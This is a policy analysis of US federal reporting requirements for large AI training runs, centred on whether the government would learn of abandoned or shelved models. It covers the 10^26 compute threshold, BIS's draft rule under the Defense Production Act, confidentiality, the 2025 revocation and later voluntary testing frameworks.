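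Companies also do a lot of work in small runs. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6 percent of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The shares for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released.

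At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent of peak performance, a run at the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million on H100s. OpenAI's other $4.5 billion would have bought about 32 such runs. Experiments use chips less efficiently, but even at 15 percent of peak, the money would have paid for 12 times as many operations as the threshold. Still, OpenAI could have spent all of it without a reportable run if each model stayed below the threshold.

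There are other ways to build a strong model below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work *Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes, identify four:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that someone has already trained;
- reusing components of existing models;
- expanding an existing model;
- spending more computing than usual when the model is in use.

Using more computing to run a model adds nothing to its training total. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this "threatens to break this entire approach" of training thresholds, because it could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. He adds that many techniques reach a plateau, so a model of GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times more computing. Among abandoned projects, the problem for thresholds mainly concerns shelved models that a company keeps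 using internally, since a run that stops halfway may leave nothing worth running at such expense.

### Should the amount of computing decide who reports?

Omaar, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation that computing thresholds could miss high-performing models. GPT-5 bears this out. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training computing, or about 6 × 10^25 operations. The opposite error occurs too. xAI trained Grok 4 on an enormous scale, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

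The case for a threshold is mostly practical. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that computing is easy to quantify, hard to hide, and dependent on chips from a few manufacturers. It also warns that developers can spread training over many sites, and recommends including the computing used to run a model in any measure of its performance. That would help regulators judge a finished model, but a company planning a run can estimate only the computing needed for training, not how much people will use the model.

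Defenders generally treat the threshold as a first filter. *Beyond Training* describes one group of them as accepting that regulators must combine it with tests of what models can do and with monitoring after release. This is sensible for products, because if a capable model slips under the threshold, outsiders can test it once it is on sale and regulators can catch up. It works poorly for abandoned projects, where the threshold is usually the only filter because nobody outside the company can test a model they have never heard of.

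Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold for the first stage of training and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from using a lot of computing power when they run. The lower threshold might have applied to Behemoth, since Meta said that reinforcement learning had improved the model's reasoning, although the company still classed it as a non-reasoning model. It would also cover far more models, including many that pose no serious risk.

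A simpler change would have been to set the reporting threshold at 10^25, the figure that the European AI Act uses to identify models with systemic risk. Behemoth and GPT-4.5 would both have been well above it, and Claude 3.5 Opus very probably would have been too. The burden would have been modest at first. Epoch AI's list contains 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25, but only seven American developers: Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. BIS had already allowed for up to 15 companies at the higher threshold. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, so BIS would have had to raise the threshold within a few years or review many more reports.

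### Which abandoned runs the threshold would have missed

The largest group is experiments. Developers test ideas on small models so that they don't waste money on big ones. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a podcast quoted by Transformer that a company wants to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it commits to a large run. Most bad ideas therefore fail in runs that use a small fraction of the 10^26 operations that triggered reporting. A government that received reports only on runs above that threshold would have seen projects that had already passed small-scale tests, and might have concluded that frontier developers fail less often than they do.

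The requirement would also have missed flagship models from companies slightly behind the leaders in computing power, as Meta was in early 2025, though it would have missed fewer over time. If Meta's largest runs grew at the industry's rate of fivefold a year, Behemoth's counterpart a year later would have taken about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, and Meta would have had to report the plan.

Growth in training compute would have done less to expose small models with unusually effective later training. A developer could train a base model with 2 × 10^25 operations, use as many again for reinforcement learning, find that the model was alarmingly good at breaking into computers, and shelve it. Such a project would matter more to national security than a larger, mediocre model like Behemoth, but the company would not have had to report it because its total compute was only 40 percent of the 10^26 threshold.

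## Who would have seen the reports, and what could they have done?

BIS would have received the reports and could probably have shared them with other federal agencies and congressional committees, but the public would not have seen them. BIS could have demanded more information and sought prosecution of a company that refused, but it could not have used the rule to stop a training run.

In the hypothetical case of the company that shelved a model after it helped novices grow a pathogen, BIS would have had the test results by 22 May. Everyone else would have known only what the company chose to announce, if it announced anything.

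### What BIS had to keep secret

BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it would treat everything companies submitted under the proposed rule as confidential, with the protections of section 705(d) of the DPA. That section, in the U.S. Code, bars officials from publishing or disclosing information if the government deems it confidential or the company that supplied it requests confidential treatment. BIS's survey regulations, published in the Federal Register (2015), deem every survey response confidential, so companies don't need to request it.

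A careful company might still have asked about confidentiality. The existing regulation, 15 CFR 702.3, covers information submitted "in response to a survey", but a company would have sent its quarterly notification without being surveyed. BIS promised in the preamble to keep notifications confidential but did not repeat the promise in the operative text.

"Confidential" in these regulations does not mean classified as a national security secret. It would still have been a crime for an official to willfully disclose a company's report, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

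The one exception is that the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, can release information after determining that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Because the DPA defines national defense broadly, an Under Secretary could perhaps have justified telling power companies that an unreleased model had found flaws in their software. Secrecy about a run that ended for lack of money seems much less likely to harm national defense. BIS would therefore have had little basis for publishing information about ordinary failures, which researchers would need to estimate how often large runs are abandoned.

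### Could anyone have used a freedom-of-information request?

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but agencies can withhold records that another law forbids them to disclose. Section 705(d) appears to be such a law, and FOIA separately exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so a request for a company's answers would almost certainly have failed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked BIS to exempt the reports from FOIA, but existing law already gave companies most of that protection.

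Requests for BIS's own records had a better chance of success. Section 705(d) protects information the government obtains from companies, which would not normally include a blank questionnaire or an internal memo about whom to survey. BIS could have invoked other exemptions for some of these records, but FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a document that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

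No one is known to have requested the companies' answers to the January 2024 survey, and no one outside government is known to have obtained them. LawAI noted in its July 2024 memo that Commerce had published no further details of the reporting requirement.

According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Complaint* (2024), the group asked Commerce in November 2023 for records of its legal authority for section 4.2, emails of Secretary Raimondo and other senior officials, and any final guidance. It sued on 10 January 2024, after Commerce missed its deadline. BIS did not issue the survey until 16 days later, so there were no answers to request yet. But the request covered records up to the day Commerce began its search, so it could have included officials' emails about the survey if the search began late enough. It is unclear what the suit produced.

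In a more recent request, dated 7 August 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked BIS and other agencies for records on a different program, the Trump administration's voluntary reviews of new models (*Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026). BIS had not acknowledged the request by 1 September, according to a court declaration from Protect Democracy (2026).

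### Other agencies and Congress

BIS probably could have shared companies' answers with other agencies, although Section 705(d) does not say whether it can. Section 4.2 required companies to give information to "the Federal Government", not just to Commerce. BIS also normally conducts its industry studies at the request of another agency, which helps choose the companies to survey.

The history of section 705 supports this reading. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph that barred disclosure of price-control records to the public "or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress repealed the paragraph in 1992. Its wording suggests that legislators explicitly banned sharing between agencies when they wanted to prevent it, and the rule that still applies contains no such ban.

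The same history helps a congressional committee less. Congress gave itself an exception in the 1953 paragraph but not in the general rule, so BIS's lawyers could have argued that a committee needed the Under Secretary's permission. If BIS had refused, the committee could have subpoenaed the companies instead, because section 705(d) does not stop a company from disclosing its own information. It is not publicly known whether BIS shared the January answers with anyone.

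### What BIS could do with a report

| Action | Could BIS take it? | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ask more questions or return incomplete answers | Yes | Proposed rule |
| Inspect records and premises, or take sworn testimony | Yes | Section 705(a) |
| Subpoena a company that did not answer | Yes, and a court could enforce the subpoena | Section 705(a) |
| Seek prosecution for a willful refusal | Yes, through the Justice Department | Section 705(c) |
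| Publish what a company reported | Only if secrecy would harm national defense | Section 705(d) |
| Require a safety measure | No | None |
| Stop or delay a training run | No | None |

The DPA also lets the government seek a court injunction against anyone who is violating the act or is about to. Failing to file a required report would have been a violation, so a judge could have ordered a company to answer BIS's questions. But the judge could not have used this provision to halt a properly reported run, even of a dangerous model, because training one would not have violated the act.

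Neither the order nor the proposed rule provided for public warnings. BIS might have been able to say in general terms that new models were getting better at finding software flaws, as long as it didn't reveal any company's results. It would have needed the Under Secretary's determination to name a model that worried it.

A company that willfully failed to report would have faced the same maximum penalties under section 705 as an official who leaked. A run just large enough to be reportable costs about $140 million in computing, some 14,000 times the maximum fine of $10,000. The prospect of prison would have mattered more, especially to whoever signed the answers. In BIS's ordinary surveys, a company official certifies that the response is complete and correct to the best of their knowledge. The draft did not require a certificate with the notification, but BIS could have asked for one with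 the detailed answers. A company that deliberately lied could also have been prosecuted under the general federal law against false statements, which carries a sentence of up to five years.

BIS could have used what it learned from the reports to act under other laws, such as the export controls it administers. Section 705(d) limits whom officials can tell about the information, but not how they can use it. According to Bullock, OpenAI asked BIS to use the reports only to ensure and verify the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The draft contained no such limit.

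LawAI discusses export controls and Title I of the Defense Production Act as possible ways to restrict AI development. In theory, the government could use Title I to reserve scarce chips for companies that met its conditions, or order a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. LawAI calls this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of the law and thinks it unlikely.

Commerce used export controls against a developer in June 2026. As Protect Democracy recounts, the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to suspend worldwide access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the restrictions entirely on 30 June. That order applied to finished models already in use, but it shows that a report to BIS could have had serious consequences for a company, even though the reporting rule gave BIS no power to intervene.

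### How would BIS have detected a false report?

BIS could return an incomplete notification only if it knew that something was missing. The draft did not schedule inspections or require companies to keep logs of their training runs, although section 705 would have allowed both. If a company left a failed run out of its notification and deleted the logs, BIS might have had nothing to inspect.

The reports on computing clusters offered a partial check, because BIS could have used a cluster's reported computing power to calculate the most training a company could do there. The smallest reportable cluster, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, could carry out about 3.1 × 10^26 operations between the April and July notifications.

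If a company with one such cluster had reported completing a run of 6 × 10^26 operations in that time, BIS could have inferred that the company had used other machines or that its figures were wrong. But if the company had reported the cluster and no run, BIS could have inferred very little, because the machines might have been idle, serving customers or running thousands of small experiments. Cluster reports were therefore more useful for detecting unreported clusters than unreported runs.

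To find an abandoned run, BIS would have needed to know how companies used their clusters. MIRI proposed asking them about this, but BIS would still have relied on the companies' own answers. The chip registry that Chaudhry proposed would have given BIS a more independent record of who had enough hardware for a large run, but not of how they used it.

When a developer rented its computers, BIS could also have questioned the cloud provider. It could have asked which customers had used enough computing for a reportable run, then compared the answer with those customers' notifications. BIS's *Industrial Base Surveys* page, which gives the rules for a current survey, states that a private non-disclosure agreement does not excuse anyone from responding. Questioning the provider was probably the best check available, because the provider has its own billing records and less reason to hide a customer's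 failure. It would not have worked for a company such as Meta or Google that trained a model in its own data centers.

The existing regulations also let BIS excuse a company from answering if it had been in business for less than a year or had closed more than 12 months earlier. These exemptions make sense for a survey of parts suppliers, but among AI developers they could have left out new companies attempting their first large run and failed companies that never finished their last run. However, BIS did not have to grant the exemptions, and few companies of either kind could have afforded a run of 10^26 operations.

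It would have been harder to prove that a company had lied about a planned run than about a past one. On its page for the current survey, BIS says it understands forecasts to be "speculative" and intends to use them only in aggregate. Treating planned runs the same way would have been fair to companies whose plans changed. But to prove that a company had lied about its plans, investigators would have needed internal evidence, such as emails, a budget or a chip reservation. The most likely source might have been an employee using the proposed confidential channel.

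### The case for secrecy, and its cost

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Anthropic wanted BIS to handle companies' answers securely, and CCIA asked for "necessary safeguards". Americans for Prosperity objected to the whole rule partly because it would put proprietary information at risk.

The security concern is strong. Anyone who stole a complete set of answers would have learned which companies held the most capable models, where their defenses were weak, and which models had done well in tests related to biological weapons. A foreign intelligence service could have learned more by breaking into BIS than by breaking into any single developer. Companies were to send their notifications by email, though BIS could have chosen a safer method for the detailed answers.

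Secrecy also makes it easier for companies to be frank about failures. If the reasons a $140 million run failed became public, rivals could avoid the same mistake at no cost, and investors might react badly. Companies had to answer whether or not BIS kept their answers secret, but the law can't easily force them to be candid. A developer that expected its answers to become public would have had its lawyers keep the explanation of a cancelled run as short as possible.

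Outside researchers would still have seen little beyond released models. They could not have used the reports to study how often large runs fail, to check whether a developer that promised to stop work on dangerous models had ever done so, or to judge whether BIS was asking good questions or responding sensibly to alarming answers. IAPS wanted a larger role for outside evaluators, civil society groups and other public bodies. Section 705(d) would have made it difficult for BIS to show them the reports, but they could have given information to BIS. For example, an evaluator that had tested a shelved model could have told BIS what it found. If its contract required silence, BIS could have sent it a mandatory questionnaire, which it would have had to answer despite the non-disclosure agreement.

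BIS could also have published combined figures, as it sometimes does after industry surveys. With at most 15 companies reporting, a statement that one run had been cancelled in the spring might have identified the developer to anyone who followed the industry. A total covering two or three years, published after a delay, would have revealed much less about any one company and still given researchers a failure rate. BIS did not propose this, and the figure's accuracy would have depended on what BIS asked about runs that had stopped.

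## What did the revocation of January 2025 end?

The revocation ended the president's instruction to collect reports on large training runs and any realistic prospect of quarterly reports. Companies had no quarterly duty at the time, because BIS had never put one into force. The revocation did not change section 705 of the DPA, so BIS could still have sent AI developers another mandatory survey if the new administration had wanted one.

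### Two orders in four days

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Section 2 revoked 78 presidential actions, including Biden's AI order, listed as item (ggg). From that day, the Secretary of Commerce was no longer instructed to require anything under section 4.2. The 10^26 reporting threshold also lost its force, since it existed only in the order and in BIS's unfinished draft rule.

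Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it. In Executive Order 14179, signed on 23 January, Trump therefore called for a review of the policies, directives and regulations that came out of Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of maintaining American dominance in AI. He gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI, but set no such deadline for BIS.

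The administration's stated reasons were general. The January 23 order describes Biden's policies as barriers to innovation and calls for AI free from ideological bias and social agendas. The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order on similar grounds. The complaint about ideology has little to do with section 4.2, which concerned security. The complaint about barriers is more relevant, but the reports would have cost large developers little and would not have delayed any training run. The administration's best argument was probably that compulsory reports could lead to compulsory approval, as critics had argued in 2024.

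The revocation ended a policy that Republicans such as Nancy Mace and Jay Obernolte had attacked for its use of the DPA. It also gave the Americans for Prosperity Foundation what it had asked BIS for. Groups such as MIRI and the Future of Life Institute lost a reporting rule they had hoped to strengthen.

The companies most likely to have to report had less at stake. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the government proposals for the AI action plan that Trump's second order required. They covered federal preemption of other regulation, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government adoption of AI, but not the restoration of mandatory reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for changes to the 2024 draft, but their requests suggest they could have accepted some version of it.

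### What became of the proposed rule?

It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposed rule. An agency can abandon a draft by never finalizing it, and nobody has to comply with it in the meantime.

The budget office's *Regulatory Reform Report* lists the regulatory and deregulatory actions that agencies completed in the fiscal year ending in September 2025. None of its nine entries for the Commerce Department carries the proposed rule's tracking number, 0694-AJ55. The only BIS entry concerns firearms licenses.

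The absence of a BIS withdrawal from the budget office's list is weak evidence that BIS took no formal step. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* says that its oceans agency finalized five deregulatory actions that year, but the list includes none of them. Withdrawing a draft that had never cost anyone anything also might not have qualified.

Commerce's statement also sets out BIS's most important plans for fiscal 2026. BIS plans to formally rescind another Biden-era AI rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export-control rule from January 2025 that it "has already stopped enforcing". The plans do not include the AI reporting rule. BIS needed a new rule to remove the diffusion rule from the regulations, but it could leave the reporting rule as it was because that rule had never reached them.

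A later administration could try to revive the draft. The Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists its legal authorities as the DPA, Obama's Executive Order 13603 and Biden's Executive Order 14110. Only the last has been revoked, but BIS would have to rewrite its justification, which relied heavily on section 4.2, and would probably need to invite comments again. The 2024 comments concerned an industry in which almost no model had passed the threshold.

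### The answers to the January 2024 survey

Neither of Trump's orders instructed BIS to destroy the survey answers or return them to the companies. BIS had collected them under section 705, whose confidentiality rule did not depend on Biden's order. It is unclear what BIS has since done with the answers.

Companies had no evident duty to keep their reports up to date. Section 4.2 instructed the Secretary to require continuing information, but BIS asked companies only once, intending to collect later changes through the quarterly rule. Unless the questionnaire required updates, a company that reported a planned run in early 2024 and dropped it that summer did not have to tell BIS. The government may therefore have records of planned runs without knowing whether they took place.

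The companies' answers to BIS would have gone out of date even if Biden's order had survived. If BIS asked for its usual one year of estimates, the period they covered ended around the time Trump revoked the order.

### What outlived the order

| Part of the system | Status after 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Section 4.2's instruction to Commerce | Ended |
| The order's interim thresholds | Ended |
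| The proposed quarterly rule | Never in force, and formal status unclear |
| The January 2024 survey | Already issued, with no known follow-up |
| Section 705 of the DPA | In force, apart from a lapse in late 2025 |
| Obama's order delegating DPA powers to agencies | In force |
| BIS's general rules for industry surveys | In force |

Commerce's statement still lists industry surveys among the work that BIS regulates, and BIS continues to run them. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced one on 3D printing. BIS could therefore ask AI developers about abandoned runs without a new presidential order on AI, but it would again have to connect the inquiry to national defense.

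In practice, the revocation ended section 4.2's instruction to collect information from AI developers. Without it, a survey of developers happens only if BIS, or an agency that asks for its help, wants one. An administration that regarded the earlier requirements as barriers to innovation had little reason to want one.

### The DPA's own expiry date

Section 705 has a weakness unrelated to Biden's order. Like most of the DPA, it expires on a fixed date unless Congress moves that date. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains that only four sections are exempt from the expiry clause. Congress has renewed provisions of the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

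The act has had four expiry dates in little more than a year:

- **30 September 2025:** Congress missed this date, and most of the act lapsed until November.
- **30 January 2026:** Congress set this date in a law passed in November 2025.
- **30 September 2026:** The annual defense act of December 2025 moved the date again, before the January deadline arrived (the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026)).
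- **11 December 2026:** Section 2004 of a stopgap funding law set the current date.

The text of section 2004 appears in the Congressional Record for 1 September 2026, when the House took up the Senate's version of the stopgap. The House passed the stopgap that day by 370 votes to 48, and it became law on 2 September (GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). The Defense Production Act (DPA) therefore did not lapse on 30 September. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in October the Energy Department committed $42 million under the DPA to a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. That money came through Title III, which has the same expiry date as section 705.

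As of 5 December 2026, section 705 is due to expire in six days. According to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026), Senate leaders hope to combine another stopgap with the annual defense bill and pass both before the deadline. Congress has used both kinds of bill to extend the DPA, so the package would be an obvious place for another extension.

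The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, would renew the DPA for longer, until 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. In June, a representative from Alabama proposed an amendment to another House bill that would have set the same date by changing only the DPA's expiry clause (Palmer (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

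H.R. 7688 would keep the power to demand information and raise the maximum fine for refusing from $10,000 to $100,000. Even $100,000 would be less than 0.1% of the computing cost of a training run at the 10^26 threshold. The same increase would apply to the maximum fine for officials who leak companies' answers. The bill would also stop the president from using this power to obtain sensitive personal information, which should not affect questions about training runs.

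Two other changes in the bill bear on the old dispute over section 4.2. The bill would let the government put its orders ahead of others under Title I only in a declared emergency or disaster. The Congressional Research Service describes no such limit on demands for information, which suggests that the bill's sponsors see surveys as a peacetime activity. But the bill would also repeal section 723, on defense exporters' offset agreements, so a future administration that wanted regular reports on AI would lose the act's clearest example of regular reporting.

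If the DPA did lapse on 11 December, BIS could not use section 705 to make new demands until Congress renewed the act. It would be unclear whether the section's confidentiality rule still applied. Companies' earlier answers would still have some protection under freedom-of-information law.

### What reports would there have been otherwise?

The quarterly duty never applied, so the loss has to be measured against the reports the government might have received if Biden's order had survived. The table compares what happened with two alternatives. In the first, BIS finalizes its draft rule unchanged in time for the notifications due on 15 April 2025. In the second, BIS never finishes the rule but repeats its survey every January.

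| | What happened | Quarterly rule | Repeated survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further rounds of reports by 5 December 2026 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Advance notice of planned runs | None | Up to six months | Perhaps a year |
| Notice that a run had stopped | None | Sometimes, by inference | Yes, if BIS asked |
| Reasons for stopping | None | Only if BIS asked | Only if BIS asked |
| Companies covered | None | All that met the rule's terms | Those BIS identified |
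| Public access to answers | None | None | None |

#### The rule made final

The quarterly rule would have given BIS successive lists of planned runs during 2025 and 2026, when models above 10^26 operations were becoming more common. Officials could have inferred some cancellations from those lists. They would also have received test results for some shelved models, but every gap in the draft rule would have remained.

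One of the seven notifications would have been due on 15 October 2025, when most of the DPA had lapsed. A company could have argued that it had no duty to file until Congress renewed the act. BIS might have recovered the missing information in January 2026, but the draft's wording would have let companies leave out runs they had both started and finished in the meantime.

This alternative also assumes an administration that wanted the reports. The incoming administration could have left the draft rule unfinished even without revoking Biden's order. If BIS had rushed out a final rule before Biden left office, revoking the order would not have repealed it, but the rule might have achieved little. BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule even though repealing that rule required formal rescission.

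Congress could also have struck down a late rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities in both houses cancel recent regulations with the president's signature. The agency then can't issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorizes it. Leaving the reporting rule as a draft therefore had one advantage for its supporters, because it avoided this restriction on later attempts.

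#### The survey repeated

The revocation came six days before the first anniversary of the January 2024 survey. BIS could have repeated the survey without a new regulation at any time while the order was in force, including in late 2024, when OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-4.5. Instead, it put its effort into the quarterly rule. The government therefore lacks some information about 2024 because of BIS's choices under Biden.

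An annual survey could have been better for learning about abandoned runs than the quarterly rule as drafted. BIS surveys usually cover several past years, but the rule's operative text required companies to list only future plans.

The invented company stopped its run partway, on 27 May. Under the quarterly rule, BIS would have received only an affirmation on 15 July. A survey sent the following 26 January would have come eight months after the company stopped, but BIS could have used it to ask how far the run had gone and why it ended. That delay would matter greatly if the company had stopped because the model was dangerous, but much less to someone trying to work out how often large runs fail.

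A survey in January 2025 might also have resolved one of the real cases. BIS could have asked OpenAI about the size and fate of the Orion run that did not become GPT-4.5. The answer would have been confidential, but the government would have known whether the project included an abandoned run above the threshold.

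## Would any later federal arrangement reveal an abandoned run?

As of December 2026, no known federal arrangement requires developers in general to tell the government that they have stopped a training run or shelved a finished model. Since revoking Biden's order, the Trump administration has mostly relied on voluntary reviews of models that companies are preparing to release. Officials can learn of some shelved models this way, mainly those a company showed to federal testers before deciding against release, but they would seldom hear of a run that stopped partway.

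### A review that starts from a planned release

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It also required them to design a voluntary framework for letting the government examine the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

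Unlike the computing threshold in Biden's order, a capability threshold can't apply to a planned run, because the model does not exist yet. This threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities, so the invented company's model, which helped novices grow a pathogen, would have been covered only if it was also good at hacking. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts this with the European AI Act's public criteria.

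A developer that joins the framework can ask whether a model "under development" is covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can help choose these partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes the window as 30 days before public release, but the order sets the window before the release to partners, which would normally come earlier.

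An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The 30-day window makes it less likely that officials will have the model when a company cancels a release. A company that cancels two months before the planned date would do so during a 90-day review, but before a 30-day review had begun.

The table shows what the government would learn from a developer that gives it the full 30 days with every covered model.

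| What happens to the model | What the government learns |
|---|---|
| The developer cancels the run before it starts | Nothing |
| The developer stops the run partway | Nothing, unless it had asked about the model during development |
| The developer finishes the model but never plans to release it | Nothing, unless it had asked about the model during development |
| The developer withdraws the model during the review | What its testers have found so far |
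| The developer releases the model to partners but never to the public | Whatever its testers found in up to 30 days |

Only the clause on models under development covers training, and it is voluntary for developers. A company could learn in March that its model is covered and drop the project in April. Like the 2024 draft, the order has no provision for reporting that a project was dropped.

This design suits the order's purpose. Hospitals and utilities need time to repair their software before the public gets a model that can find its flaws, and they face no such deadline if the model stays in the laboratory. But a shelved model also shows what other companies may soon build. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), an essay published a month before the order, recounts that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities.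 OpenAI later developed a model with similar abilities. If Anthropic had quietly shelved Mythos instead of announcing it, the government might have had less warning of OpenAI's model.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Even if none of that happens, the review would miss a model that its developer doesn't intend to release. Democratic representative Don Beyer's criticism also concerned public releases. He complained that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review", JURIST reports.

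By its own terms, Section 3 does not authorize a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. This does not rule out mandatory reports, because a company can be required to report a run without having to wait for permission. It also does not limit the government's powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used such powers against Anthropic ten days later.

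### What happened after the August deadline

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final and that industry partners would meet to discuss it the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would begin using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The testing metrics were also undisclosed (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still not public on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

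The final framework could therefore go further than the order, for example by asking developers to tell the agencies when they drop a model they had submitted, but outsiders can't check whether it does. BIS was less secretive in 2024. It proposed to keep companies' answers confidential, but it published its thresholds, its schedule and the subjects of its questions.

It is also hard to tell who takes part. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in late June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for government review and the White House was urging Meta to join them. The framework did not exist yet, so this probably refers to the Commerce Department's testing agreements. Meta's absence is notable because it trained Behemoth, the best-documented shelved model.

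On 29 September, Trump signed a separate voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

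The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

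An auditor might be the outsider most likely to learn of an abandoned run. To judge whether a company's controls work, the auditor could reasonably ask when those controls last halted training or blocked a release. But the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board, and none of the commitments described in these reports includes sharing them with the government. An auditor of safety controls would also have little reason to examine a run that ended because the model was mediocre.

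### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

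These agreements are more likely than the 30-day review to reveal a shelved model. In its May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST wrote that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, "including on state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased". Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and evaluators from across the government may take part. If a developer later shelves an unreleased model that CAISI evaluated, federal officials will already have tested it. Under the 2024 draft, BIS would have had only the company's account of its own tests.

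However, some of these unreleased models may have been awaiting launch rather than abandoned, and others may have been available to selected partners, as Mythos was that spring. NIST did not say how many models were unreleased or whether their developers had abandoned any of them.

According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". That wording doesn't clearly cover a model that is never released, although a developer could still offer access to one. NIST describes the newer agreements as covering evaluations, research and information-sharing, and mentions no duty to report planned runs or dropped projects. CAISI has nothing to test if a company cancels a run before it starts, and a company that stops a run at 30 percent has little reason to send CAISI the partly trained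 weights.

Ball and Frazier argue that developers have a strong incentive to cooperate, because none would want to be blamed for cyberattacks after bypassing federal testing. That is persuasive for a model headed for release. A company that decides against release loses most of that incentive, although it might still worry about someone stealing the weights. A developer is also more likely to want federal help with a model that looks dangerous than with one that just performs poorly. The agreements would therefore be a poor way to learn about expensive failures like Behemoth.

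Ball and Frazier doubt that the president could make the reviews compulsory. They conclude that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities". But asking whether a run has ended is a much smaller demand than asking for the model. Section 705 would authorize that question as long as Congress keeps the section in force.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The export controls that Commerce imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 did not depend on any reporting system. The department's letter, which arrived on 12 June, required a license before Anthropic gave any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

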